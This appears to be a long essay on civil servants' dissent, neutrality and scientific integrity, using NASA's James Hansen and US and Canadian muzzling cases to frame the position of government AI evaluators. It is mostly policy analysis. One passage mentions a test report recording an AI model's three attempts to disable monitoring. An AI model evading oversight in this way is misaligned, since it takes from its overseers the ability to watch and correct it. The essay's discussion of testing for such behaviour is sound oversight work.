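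O'Leary's cases do not all support the same conclusion. In Nevada, officials quietly built a coalition of outside groups to get water for a wildlife refuge that was drying up, and their cause won democratic approval when Congress later authorised the purchase of water for it. Claude Ferguson, a Forest Service supervisor in Indiana, sided with a lawsuit against his own agency over off-road vehicles, which ended his career there. O'Leary thinks that managers will never get rid of guerrillas and should treat dissent as useful information, but she does not assume that guerrillas are right.

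An AI evaluator who thinks a policy dangerous could easily begin to undermine it. She might spend three weeks on a one-week test to delay a release, or send a draft report to a friend at a safety nonprofit. She might calculate that even a leak that reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing all 8 billion people by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average.

That calculation would justify almost any disobedience, which is a good reason to distrust it. Its weakest assumption is that a leak would reduce the danger at all. Companies might stop giving testers their unreleased models. An administration that already doubted the testers could close the programme, leaving nobody to look for loss of control.

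Officials with the opposite conviction can also resist in secret. A colleague who believes that people die when delays to AI postpone new medicines could rush the evaluator's tests or deliberately lose her memos. Each would think the stakes excused the deception, and the minister would get dishonest results from both.

A mistaken leak also becomes more likely as the number of potential leakers grows. Suppose ten officials each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must leak a report. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. They propose that people in that position give weight to the fact that others with the same information have held back.

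An opinion piece in Civil Service World, prompted by cuts to foreign aid, made the British case against leaking over policy disagreements. The writer had helped to introduce welfare rules in the late 1980s despite considering them draconian, and had tried to change them from inside. The writer argues that an official who passes on documents because she dislikes a decision is leaking, not whistleblowing, and damages the impartiality of the service as much as a hostile minister does.

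The open alternative is to resign. Three American diplomats did so over the Iraq war after using the Dissent Channel. The evaluator could then campaign for testing laws as a private citizen, though she would still have to protect confidential results. But the government would lose one of the people most likely to notice the danger she fears.

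## What happened to government climate scientists who spoke out?

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, warned the public about global warming for 25 years before he left the government. Political appointees tried to restrict him in 2005, and the resulting scandal led NASA to rewrite its rules. His case is probably the best-documented precedent for an evaluator who fears an AI catastrophe, though he had advantages that the evaluator lacks.

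### James Hansen at NASA

James Hansen became director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a climate laboratory in New York, in 1981. In June 1988 he told a Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was getting warmer and that this was not just natural variation. The next year the White House budget office rewrote part of his testimony for another hearing to make his conclusions sound less reliable. Hansen told Senator Al Gore beforehand, and Gore asked him about the changes at the hearing.

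A week before the 2004 presidential election, Hansen said in a speech in Iowa that the Bush administration was muzzling climate scientists and that he planned to vote for John Kerry. The Hatch Act lets an official say this off duty. But the speech gave critics a reason to call him partisan, and they also pointed out that he had accepted a $250,000 award in 2001 from a foundation headed by Kerry's wife.

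The main clash came in December 2005. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008), Hansen told a scientific meeting that two or three degrees of warming could raise the sea by 25 metres, and that the world could prevent this by slowing the growth of emissions. He began by saying that these views were his own, not NASA's. The same day, his institute posted data showing that 2005 was the warmest year in a century. When ABC News reported the data, officials at headquarters were furious that they had not known about the story.

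Two senior press officials, David Mould and Dean Acosta, then told the institute that headquarters had to approve every interview and everything it posted online. Mould said he was "tired of Jim Hansen trying to run an independent press operation". When a National Public Radio programme asked to interview Hansen, the press office offered his superiors instead. The programme wanted only Hansen, so George Deutsch, a 24-year-old political appointee, refused the request. Another press officer warned of "dire consequences" if Hansen gave the interview.

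Hansen told the New York Times, which published the story on 29 January 2006. Within a week, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, announced that the press office should not alter or filter scientific findings. Deutsch resigned after it emerged that he had not finished the degree listed on his CV. A new policy that took effect that August lets scientists talk to journalists about their work and draw conclusions from it. They should tell their managers beforehand if possible, and distinguish professional conclusions from personal views. Press officers may edit a news release but may not change the data, and scientists can appeal.

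NASA's inspector general interviewed 59 witnesses and concluded in 2008 that the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science for more than a year. In one case, a scientist drafted a news release saying the Antarctic ozone hole was the fifth largest on record. Headquarters rewrote the opening to say the hole was smaller than in previous years. This was technically correct, but journalists then asked the scientist why the hole was shrinking. Three people also told investigators that a senior press official had postponed a press conference about a new satellite's results until after the 2004 election.

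The inspector general found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's leaders had ordered any of this. NASA had not interfered with the research itself, and none of the 287 authors surveyed at four of its centres reported suppression. Hansen gave about 20 interviews in the three months around the dispute. Spending at his institute rose from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006. According to SpaceNews, Griffin stood by Mould and called the allegations against him unsupported.

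The report also accepted part of the press office's case. Hansen ran a leading government laboratory, so even with a disclaimer, listeners would reasonably connect his views with his job and NASA would have to answer questions about them.

A NASA manager advised Hansen to discuss science and leave policy alone, but Hansen became more political. In 2008 he testified in an English court for Greenpeace activists who had painted a slogan on the chimney of a coal power station, and the jury acquitted them. Police arrested him in 2009 at a protest against coal mining in West Virginia, and later at protests outside the White House. He kept his post until 2013, when he retired at 72, partly so that he could join lawsuits against the government.

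Hansen kept his job because he was hard to silence. He directed a laboratory, had contacts in the Senate and the press, and had his supervisors' support. In 2006, a less famous colleague at his institute gave up on a news release about smog and Arctic warming after a press officer told him that pursuing it would be a waste of time.

### How common was the interference?

To find out how many scientists had faced this kind of pressure, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stronger climate policy, sent a survey to 1,630 federal climate scientists, and 279 replied (*UCS Climate Scientist Survey Text and Responses (Federal)*, 2007). According to the full report, *Atmosphere of Pressure* (Donaghy, Freeman and colleagues, 2007), about 150 of them said they had personally experienced political interference in the previous five years. Nearly half of those who answered said they had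 felt or seen pressure to remove terms such as "global warming" from their communications.

Scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to reply to the survey. Among those who replied, 54% reported interference. If none of the others had experienced any, the share affected would be about 9% of everyone on the mailing list. The true share probably lies between the two. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-1060*, a speaker told critics of the survey's size that a single case of political tampering was too many. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the cases don't matter, but it does not show that interference was widespread.

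In Canada, the complaints concerned the government of Stephen Harper, a Conservative who was prime minister from 2006 to 2015. In 2010 a government geologist had to wait for approval from the minister's office before he could discuss his study of a flood 13,000 years ago. An internal analysis by the environment department, leaked that year, found that media coverage of its climate science had fallen by more than 80% since the department tightened its rules on interviews in 2007.

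In a 2013 survey by the scientists' union, nine in ten of the members who replied felt that they could not speak freely to the media about their work. Nearly a quarter said that someone had directly asked them to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons. The union was in dispute with the government, so the second result is better evidence, because it concerns specific requests rather than feelings.

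| Survey | Invited | Replied | Main finding | Share of everyone invited, if nobody else was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US climate scientists, 2007 | 1,630 | 279 (17%) | About 150 had experienced interference | 9% |
| Canadian government scientists, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 (26%) | 24% had been asked to omit or alter information | 6% |
| US scientists in 16 agencies, 2018 | More than 63,000 | 4,211 (7%) | About half thought political interests got in the way of science-based decisions | 3% |

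Canada's information commissioner, Suzanne Legault, investigated the conduct of five federal science bodies from 2002 to 2014. According to the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2017-2018 Annexes*, the written communications policies were consistent with openness, but the institutions did not apply them that way, and officials who took part in the investigation showed the same fear that the union had found. Legault was appointed under Harper, according to the National Observer, so her findings are hard to dismiss as partisan. But the period she investigated began before he took office, so he may not have been responsible for everything she found.

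Her investigation lasted almost five years and ended more than two years after voters removed Harper's government. The Liberals who replaced it had promised to end the muzzling, but when the union repeated its survey in 2017, just over half of respondents still felt unable to speak freely. The government issued a new policy protecting scientists in 2018.

### Who clears what a scientist says

Many American agencies adopted scientific integrity policies after President Obama asked for them in 2009. These policies generally protect findings from political editing and set out when scientists may speak for themselves. For scientists at NIST, the US testing centre's parent agency, the most important rules on speaking are still those in the Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), which classifies an employee's statements by subject and by whether she makes them as part of her job.

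| What the evaluator does | Who checks it | Grounds for stopping it | How she labels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents research results as part of her job | The head of her agency, or a delegate, approves any written material | Not the policy, budget or management implications | As her own conclusion, if people could mistake it for the department's |
| Makes an official statement about policy | Her agency and, for the media, the press office | Few limits, and only designated spokespeople may speak to policy officially | As the department's view |
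| Writes about her field in her own time | Her agency reviews it within 14 days | Restricted information, ethics violations, or views that she wrongly attributes to the department | As her personal view, if people could mistake it for the department's |
| Writes in her own time about something unrelated to the department's work | Nobody | None | No label needed |

The evaluator's essay in favour of compulsory AI testing, which she could lawfully publish under the Hatch Act, would fall in the third row. She would have to send it to her agency first and write it outside working hours, without using government equipment or help from colleagues on duty. The reviewers could not object to her opinion, but she could miss a debate in the news during the two-week review.

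If she adds a sentence about policy to an official research talk, the talk moves from the first row to the second and loses its main protection. Hansen's 2005 speech covered both sea levels and emissions, so it would not have counted as pure research under these rules. Scientists therefore have a practical reason to keep findings separate from recommendations.

An employee can appeal if her agency blocks a research talk or edits an official statement so that it becomes scientifically inaccurate. She has 45 days to appeal, and the department should rule within two working days, which is much faster than most official routes for dissent.

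In 2007 the Commerce Department repealed a policy that had encouraged scientists at NOAA, its weather and ocean agency, to speak "freely and openly", according to the *Open Science Petition* (2010) by PEER, a group that represents environmental officials.

NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) forbade political interference in designing, conducting or reporting research. It told scientists speaking officially not to judge government policy without approval, but let them give personal opinions if they made clear they were not speaking for the agency. They could also name NIST in a social media profile. An evaluator could therefore write "I work at NIST, but these are my own views" above a post about AI risk.

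### The Gold Standard Science order

President Trump changed the basis of these policies in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal science to meet nine standards, including being reproducible, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to these standards. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told AIP, which publishes science policy news, that the order offered a way to change scientific cultures that resist it.

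Under the order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent", a rule that could matter a great deal for AI. The order's main climate example is a scenario that assumes the world will burn more coal by 2100 than it can probably mine. This complaint has some merit, since the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that presenting that scenario as business as usual was misleading.

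But a testing body has to look for unlikely disasters, and the order does not define "highly unlikely". The evaluator could say that a 10% chance of catastrophe is well above any sensible threshold. Her director could cite the superforecasters' 0.38% to argue the opposite. The evaluator would do better to argue that a test for loss of control is "pertinent" to the centre's work, whatever the odds.

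Enforcement is the more serious problem. A senior political appointee in each agency oversees complaints that someone has broken the rules and may refer employees for discipline. The order tells agencies to consider dissenting views and protect alternative scientific opinions, but an appointee who wants a cautious report withdrawn because it is inconvenient can now call it a breach of scientific standards.

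In June 2025 NOAA closed its main public climate website and redirected visitors to another page, with a banner that cited the order. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, the administration never explained which standard the site had failed.

The order returned agencies to the policies in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office, until they wrote new ones. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Restores Gold Standard Science Across Federal Decision-Making* (2025) announced the return of a 2018 policy. The Energy Department approved a new order in August 2026, and the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) took effect two weeks later.

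Under the Commerce order, a scientific integrity officer has 14 days to decide whether a complaint deserves an investigation. If so, and if the bureau has no procedure of its own, five employees, including three subject experts, have up to 120 days to investigate. Complaints about staff who work directly for the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general, which is a useful safeguard. But the officer reports to the deputy secretary, a political appointee, and the order doesn't mention political interference. It also has no new rules on talking to the media, so the 2008 policy still governs interviews and essays.

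It is unclear how much of NIST's 2024 policy is still in force. SPARC's *GSS Policy Brief* (2025) reported that NIST was updating the policy to include the nine standards. Commerce lets its bureaus keep their own policies if these do not conflict with the department's. An evaluator who may want to rely on the 2024 ban on political interference should therefore ask in advance which version of the policy applies.

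The executive order also requires agencies to publish the data behind findings that matter for policy, where security and other rules allow. This may not forbid the White House's halt on the testing centre's reports, because the head of the agency decides whether the order applies to national security work, and much of the centre's work could qualify.

### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

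Hansen's managers worried about NASA's reputation, and researchers have since tested whether a scientist who campaigns loses the public's trust. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues published an experiment with 1,235 American adults. Each read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from a report of new data to a call for a particular policy.

The scientist lost credibility in only one of the six versions, where he called for more nuclear power plants, and not in the one where he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a whole was about the same in all six.

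The experiment could easily have missed a small loss of credibility. With about 200 people reading each post, it would probably have detected only a loss larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings vary. Reading one post is also very different from following a scientist through years of protests and arrests.

A second experiment that year, by Lindsey Beall and colleagues, involved 2,453 American adults and covered four topics: flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Backing a solution sometimes raised a scientist's credibility and in one case lowered it. The results depended partly on whether readers thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

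Supporting a party seems to damage trust much more. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. In an experiment on 4,260 Americans, published in 2023, Floyd Zhang showed the endorsement to some of the participants. Trump supporters who saw it trusted Nature less, and asked for its articles on Covid vaccines over a third less often than Trump supporters who had not. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

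Neither country's law fits these results well. The Hatch Act lets the American evaluator endorse a candidate off duty, the form of advocacy most likely to lose her the trust of half the country. British rules also stop her counterpart from publicly arguing for a policy, though doing so seems to damage trust much less. The British restriction may still be justified by its effect on ministers, because none of these experiments tested whether a minister trusts an adviser who has campaigned against him.

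### How far the comparison with AI holds

NASA's case supports the concern about the White House's informal requests to the US testing centre. NASA's press officials gave many of their instructions by phone, and the inspector general could not establish who had rewritten a 2004 release about Antarctica because nobody had documented the edits.

The science of climate change is less similar to that of AI risk. When Hansen spoke in 2005, most climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet, and thermometer records went back to the 19th century. Outsiders who distrusted him could check his data, so his activism did little harm to the case for warming. Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted the temperature records, built his own from scratch with a team at Berkeley, partly with money from a foundation linked to the oil industry. By 2012 he had found much the same warming.

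Experts disagree far more widely about an AI catastrophe than about climate change, and no record of past cases can settle the dispute. If the evaluator became as outspoken as Hansen, people could dismiss her 10% estimate as a campaigner's number, and she would have no data like Muller's to answer them with.

Confidential data weakens her position further. NASA's scientists could publish in journals when the press office buried a news release, and the inspector general found that most of the science had come out that way. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model often cannot do this, because the results contain a company's secrets. Commerce's 2008 policy bars managers from blocking research communications for policy reasons, but a report that includes proprietary information does not count as one. A company that wanted to avoid embarrassment could label more of its information as secret.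 The centre could limit this by agreeing with each developer, before testing starts, which results it may publish.

Many evaluators are newcomers on short contracts. Hansen had run his laboratory for 24 years when the press office tried to restrict him, and he had job protection that newcomers lack. Even a laboratory director might now be in Schedule Policy/Career and have less protection than Hansen did. However, a recruit from industry may be able to return to a higher salary, so she may fear losing a government job less than a climate scientist with few other employers would.

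Hansen's story is persuasive partly because later evidence supported him about warming. Rules for AI evaluators also have to work for those who turn out to be wrong, and nobody yet knows who they are. NASA's 2006 rule on editing would work for them because it protects data without requiring anyone to agree with the scientist. Applied to AI, it would stop a press officer from deleting a report's account of three attempts to disable monitoring, whether or not he shared the evaluator's fears. It would not oblige the government to publish her 10% estimate, which she could still give as her own view.

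## Should officials be neutral experts or believers in a mission?

NASA's press officers wanted scientists to report their data and leave policy to others, and many people admired James Hansen for refusing. Scholars of public administration have long disagreed about which kind of official a democracy needs. Some favour neutral competence, the ideal of expert officials who serve any elected leadership with equal skill and candour. Others think government works better when officials have mission commitment, a personal attachment to their agency's purpose.

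### Politics and administration

In 1887, four years after the Pendleton Act, Woodrow Wilson, then a professor, published *The Study of Administration*. He argued that politicians should decide what government does and that trained officials should carry it out without party interference. Some Americans distrusted efficient administration because they associated it with European monarchies. Wilson replied that Americans could adopt the monarchies' methods without their aims, just as a person can learn to sharpen a knife by watching a murderer without becoming a murderer.

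In a 1919 lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that an official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed. The politician then bears responsibility for the choice. Weber also saw a weakness in this arrangement, because a minister is an amateur dealing with trained experts who tend to keep what they know to themselves.

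In AI testing, setting policy is hard to separate from carrying it out. A minister may order officials to test dangerous models, but the evaluator who decides which models count as dangerous sets part of the policy.

The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer argued in 1940 and 1941 about what should keep officials responsible. Friedrich thought that politicians could no longer control technical work in detail, so a responsible official should answer to public feeling and to the standards of fellow experts, who could recognise bad work. Finer replied that a sense of duty is no substitute for making officials answer to someone who can correct or dismiss them. He wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible.

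Neither safeguard works well for AI. Friedrich's requires a profession with settled standards, but AI evaluation is only a few years old, and many of its experts come from the same companies and nonprofits. Finer's requires politicians who understand what they are directing. Still, a minister who cannot judge a test for self-replication can order officials to run it or drop it, and voters can hold him to account for the order. Voters have no such control over experts who approve of each other's work.

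The political scientist Herbert Kaufman argued in 1956 that Americans had pursued three competing values in government. They first wanted representative government, so they elected many officials. When patronage spread, they turned to neutral competence. That scattered power among independent boards, so they wanted a strong chief executive to pull the government together. Kaufman expected neutral competence to clash with the desire for a strong chief executive, and it did in 2026 at the US testing centre, where the White House wanted control over what expert staff published.

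Hugh Heclo defended neutral competence in 1975, when he feared that the president's budget office was losing it. He wanted officials to give their political bosses their best independent judgment rather than be indifferent, and to stay uncommitted enough to do the same for the next ones. He called this a "loyalty that argues back". By his standard, an evaluator who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may tell a minister repeatedly that his policy is reckless. She fails that standard only if her conviction stops her from working as hard and as frankly for a minister who rejects it.

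Terry Moe, another political scientist, argued in 1985 that presidents have little reason to want officials like Heclo's. Voters blame a president for nearly everything the government does, so he wants "responsive competence", meaning officials skilled enough to do the work and loyal enough to do it his way. He can get this by appointing allies and by moving decisions into the White House. The reported pressure on Collin Burns to resign and the plan to move three of the centre's officials to the White House fit this pattern. Moe thought presidents of either party would face the same incentives.

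In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs distinguished officials by what they want. Climbers seek promotion, conservers seek security, and zealots energetically pursue a narrow policy whatever others think. Downs thought zealots were useful for starting new agencies and forcing through change, but poor at running large agencies because they neglect everything outside their cause.

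Charles Goodsell viewed officials' conviction more favorably. In *Mission Mystique* (2011), he studied agencies such as the National Park Service and the National Weather Service, and argued that pride in a shared mission produces effort that rules and pay cannot. He also wanted these agencies to stay open to challenges to their beliefs.

A devoted Weather Service forecaster wants her hurricane warning to be right, even if the storm then turns out to sea. UK AISI's founding aim of minimising surprise is similar, and an evaluator can believe in it passionately without needing AI to prove dangerous. But an evaluator who thinks her mission is to prevent a catastrophe may start to treat reassuring results as obstacles.

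### When a biased expert is worth trusting

Economists and political scientists have framed this dispute as a question about delegation, asking whether a leader who knows little should leave a decision to an official who knows more but wants something different.

Suppose a minister must decide how long a company should test a model before releasing it. The right answer for him is either four months or eight, with equal odds, and the evaluator knows which. If the harm grows with the square of the mistake, a minister deciding alone will choose six months and be wrong by two either way. His loss is then 2² = 4, which is also the variance of the right answer.

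The evaluator has run the tests and knows the answer, but she always wants one month more than the minister would. She chooses five months where he would choose four, and nine where he would choose eight, so his loss is 1² = 1. In general, a leader who decides without the expert's information has an average loss equal to the variance of the best choice. If he delegates to an expert whose preference differs from his by b, his loss is b². He should therefore delegate when b² is smaller than the variance. In this example, the minister should prefer a biased expert to his own guess as long as her bias is under two months.

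The minister can do better still by capping the official's choice. In the model in Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), lawmakers set limits of this kind. The table gives the minister's average loss in the example, with the cap in the last column.

| Evaluator's bias | Minister decides alone | Evaluator decides freely | Evaluator decides, but only between four and eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
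| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 extra month | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 extra months | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 extra months | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |

The cap works because the evaluator cannot add a month when the right answer is already eight. Gailmard and Patty measure a mistake by its size instead of its square, but the break-even point in this example would still be two months.

The argument assumes that the evaluator knows the right answer, which nobody does for catastrophic AI risk. Suppose her tests point the right way only three times out of four. A sensible evaluator would hedge and, with her extra month included, choose eight months when the tests pointed to eight and six when they pointed to four. The minister's average loss would be 4, the same as if he had guessed. A modest bias is therefore worth tolerating only if the evaluator knows much more than the minister.

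For delegation to make sense, the minister must also know roughly how biased the official is, and he must be unable to get the information from her directly. If she told him what she knew, as a frank briefing is meant to do, he could make the decision himself and his loss would be zero. Delegation matters most for choices that never reach him, such as which of two tests to run or when to stop looking for a problem.

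The most contentious assumption is that the minister's preference is the right one. An evaluator who thinks he gives too little weight to eight billion lives will not accept that her extra month is a bias. The formula cannot settle that disagreement, because it measures the loss from that month only by the preference of the minister, who is entitled to disagree with her.

### Who bothers to become an expert?

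Gailmard and Patty asked why any government official would become an expert. In their model, outside jobs pay more, and at least some of what an official learns is useful only in the job. Some officials are zealots, who care about what policy achieves, and the rest are slackers, who care only about pay. Each official decides whether to put effort into learning the subject, and later whether to stay. Lawmakers cannot tell who is a zealot, but they can see who has become an expert and can give those officials more freedom.

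Slackers, who don't value influence over policy, never develop expertise because they gain nothing from it, and they soon leave for better pay. Zealots do value that influence, and they may develop expertise because lawmakers in effect reward it this way.

A simplified example shows how job security encourages officials to learn their subject. Suppose a zealot values later influence over policy at £100,000, staying in government would cost her £50,000 in lost pay, and learning the subject takes effort that she values at £30,000. If she is certain to keep her job, learning brings her £50,000, after the lost pay, for £30,000 of effort. If she has only an even chance of keeping it, she can expect £25,000, so learning is no longer worthwhile. People usually defend secure jobs as a protection against patronage. Gailmard and Patty add that few officials would become experts without job security.

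In Gailmard and Patty's model, either nobody acquires expertise or the experts are people with strong views, which they call "politicized competence". The model has no outcome in which neutral experts serve whatever lawmakers want. Lawmakers may reasonably prefer to have no experts if officials' views are very far from their own.

This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. Gailmard and Patty rule out paying officials extra for expertise, and they acknowledge that neutral competence could survive if officials and lawmakers already agreed. The model also leaves out people who learn out of curiosity or professional pride, a group that may include many good scientists.

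AI testing fits Gailmard and Patty's model imperfectly, because evaluators can take their main skills, such as uncovering an AI system's hidden abilities, to a company. Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to job-specific expertise, though it holds even if only part of an official's expertise is job-specific. Evaluators do learn some things specific to the job, such as how to combine AI tests with classified knowledge of weapons, or how their department makes decisions.

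The pay gap probably matters more. UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 is high for the civil service but low for the AI industry, so people who stay for years are likely to care about the work for its own sake. A government that keeps salaries low while demanding experts with no strong views may end up with few experts. Contracts of a year or two and Schedule Policy/Career make the problem worse, because both give officials less reason to learn things that are useful only in government.

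The model also implies, less obviously, that a zealot has less reason to stay if another zealot would probably replace her, since an expert would still be shaping policy. A testing body full of people who fear AI might therefore lose them to industry more easily than one where each of them thinks few others share her fear.

### Officials who serve the other party's president

Most of the evidence about how officials' views affect their work comes from the United States, and more of it concerns party affiliation than commitment to a mission. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with the president, but the share of Democrats among career officials stayed almost constant. At any time, many career officials were working for a president from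 the other party.

To find out whether this affected their work, the researchers studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government. Across 1,079,923 contracts, they tracked how each officer's results changed when a new president took office. They compared each officer with herself, which avoids comparing diligent people with careless ones.

The average contract cost 18.6% more than its initial price. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun grew by about 1% of the initial price, or about 6% of the average overrun. That would add about $11,000 to a $1 million contract. The effect was similar around the Bush–Obama and Obama–Trump transitions, so it was not specific to one president or party. It was concentrated in contracts above $25,000, where an officer's judgment probably matters more, with no clear effect in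 smaller ones. Under a president of the other party, long contracts also finished later, by about 4% of the average delay.

Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that mismatched officers had heavier workloads or harder contracts, or that good work did less for their promotion prospects. They suspect that lower morale caused the overruns. In a government staff survey, employees who were more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. But the survey did not ask about party, so the researchers inferred it from sex, minority status and department, which makes the morale explanation less certain than the overruns themselves.

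The pattern looks more like discouragement than the deliberate resistance of guerrilla government, and the harm is modest. The harm could be greater with an AI evaluator, whose work takes more judgment than buying office services. But an evaluator's party may have little to do with her views on AI. A Republican who fears losing control of AI might work happily for a Democratic president until he cancelled her tests.

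Krause and Lewis (2024) studied whole agencies and came closer to measuring mission. Their conference paper, *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide*, compared 139 federal agencies between 2002 and 2022 and found that those whose goals conflicted with the president's performed worse. The gap appeared after a president's first year in office and grew over the term. They defined performance as how competently an agency did the job the law gave it, which politicians of either party could in principle agree on.

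There are two proposed explanations for an agency's poor performance, with opposite implications for committed officials. One is that staff who joined for the old mission adapt slowly, partly because colleagues who share it influence promotions. The other is that leaders damage agencies they dislike. In 2017 President Trump put Mick Mulvaney in charge of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Mulvaney had wanted to abolish when he was in Congress. Consumer groups complained about abandoned investigations and closed offices. If the bureau performed badly after that, its staff's commitment may have had little to do with it.

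### Do the president's own people perform better?

If committed career officials cause friction, a president might fill the top posts with people who share his aims. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, tested how well this works using scores from 0 to 100 that the Bush administration gave federal programmes. The scores covered design, planning, management and results, with results counting for half. According to Good Authority, a political science site, the sample included more than 600 programmes run by 242 managers, three-quarters of whom were political appointees.

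Programmes run by politically appointed bureau chiefs scored systematically lower than those run by career officials. The appointees were better educated on average and had more management experience outside government, but neither was related to the scores. The scores were related to experience in the bureau and time in the job, and career managers had more of both.

Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, extended the work to 1,016 programmes. They judged which scores were reliable from survey responses on whether the scores reflected real differences between an agency's programmes. Career managers again did better than appointees, according to a summary by Vanderbilt University (2019).

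The scores are open to question. White House budget officials helped to set them, and *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* notes earlier findings that liberal agencies did worse in the reviews. Lewis (2011), in his *Web Appendix for “Testing Pendleton’s Premise”*, considered whether some appointees wanted their programmes to fail. If so, a low score might reflect what the president wanted instead of poor management.

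The comparison also doesn't directly test neutrality against belief. A career chief with 20 years in the same bureau may be a neutral expert or strongly committed to its mission. The results are evidence against responsive competence as a way to run programmes well, and they suggest that long experience is valuable whatever an official believes. That is a concern for the US testing centre, which changed leaders several times in 2026.

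### Four ways to use committed experts

Most people who can test advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it or for groups that worry about it. A government that hired only experts with no stake would have very few candidates, but it can hire experts who have one and try to limit the harm their views might do.

Recruiting people with different backgrounds and views can make their biases cancel out. If one evaluator wants a month too much testing and another wants a month too little, their average is right, but averaging doesn't help if both want a month too much. A testing body would therefore gain more from a security specialist, a biologist and someone who thinks talk of extinction is overblown than from another recruit from a safety nonprofit.

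There is some evidence that teams of political appointees and career officials forecast better. Lewis cites research on American state governments which found that agencies combining political and career elements, such as an appointed director with career staff, made the most accurate economic forecasts. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Gallo and Lewis also favour such teams.

Sceptics are hard to find because someone who thinks advanced AI is harmless has little reason to take a large pay cut to test it. Forand, Ujhelyi and Ting (2022) model a similar kind of self-selection, in which people decide whether to join government based on the policies they might have to carry out. A testing body may need to recruit sceptics deliberately, perhaps through short secondments from universities.

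Publishing test methods reduces the advantage that a committed expert has over everyone else. It takes little effort, and critics can often run an evaluator's test on another model even when her results contain company secrets. Some details must stay private because developers could train their models to pass a known test. Publication also doesn't reveal which tests she chose not to run.

**Outside review** can cover that gap if reviewers see the full list of tests the evaluator considered. It also makes Friedrich's idea of answering to fellow experts more likely to work, provided the reviewers come from outside her circle. *Administrative Reform, Political Ideology, and Bureaucratic Effort* includes the hypothesis that agencies at odds with their political leaders work harder when those leaders can monitor them, because they have doubters to satisfy. An evaluator who knows that a sceptic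 will read her logs may likewise take more care. But reviewers need time with a model and the company's permission.

Political appointment is the most transparent way to bring people with strong views on AI risk into government. A president or prime minister who fears an AI catastrophe can appoint an adviser who shares that fear. Everyone then knows why she is there, and she leaves office when the leader does. She can argue publicly for a law, within her government's rules, while career evaluators provide the test results.

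Political appointment would be a poor way to choose the people who evaluate AI models. The next president could replace them all with people who think the danger is imaginary, and the results would change for reasons unrelated to the models. Experienced staff may also leave. According to The Wilson Quarterly, many career professionals left the Federal Emergency Management Agency when Joe Allbaugh, George W. Bush's former campaign manager, ran it from 2001 to 2003.

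Publishing methods is the best first step for AI testing because it takes little effort and helps critics on every side. Mixed recruitment and outside review are worth the extra effort where judgment matters most, such as setting thresholds for loss of control. Committed appointees belong in posts where they choose policy.

### Does neutrality favour existing policy?

The strongest argument for hiring believers is that the work might not get done without them. Safety nonprofits were asking about self-replication before most governments did. Someone who thinks a danger is far-fetched is unlikely to spend a year looking for it, and will probably leave when a company offers to double her salary. A government may need officials who worry more than the average voter does about a danger that nobody has seen before.

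The strongest argument for neutral competence is that a government has to choose its officials before anyone knows which believers are right. The scientists who objected to Paul Christiano's appointment, for example, could not point to a flawed test he had run. An official convinced that AI will save millions of lives may be as sincere and expert as an evaluator worried about its risks, and both will keep their jobs after the next election. If each carries out only the policies she believes in, electing a new government may not change what the government does.

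Believers can reply that an official who refuses to go beyond the evidence helps keep existing AI policy in place, even if she thinks it dangerous. Suppose an evaluator reports that there is not enough evidence to say whether a model is safe. UK AISI and the US testing centre test models under voluntary agreements, so the company may release the model anyway. If a drug regulator reported the same about a new medicine, the medicine would normally stay off the market, because its maker has to show that it is safe and effective. The effect of the same cautious finding depends on what the law allows by default.

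This objection is right about the effect, but it doesn't justify the evaluator raising the alarm on weaker evidence to make up for a lax law. Elected politicians decide who has to prove what, and an official who quietly changes that rule takes the decision from them. The evaluator can instead tell the minister what will happen if he doesn't act: "We can't say whether this model is safe. Unless you ask the company to wait, it will release the model on Monday." If he then does nothing, voters can judge him for that choice.

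Believers may answer that ministers often never chose the existing rule and have not yet considered AI. That is a fair complaint, and a good reason for the evaluator to raise the question early and often, even with ministers who would rather not hear it. A colleague who thinks the rules are too strict has the same duty. If a company has been waiting three months because nobody has read the test report, he should tell the minister that this delay is also a choice.
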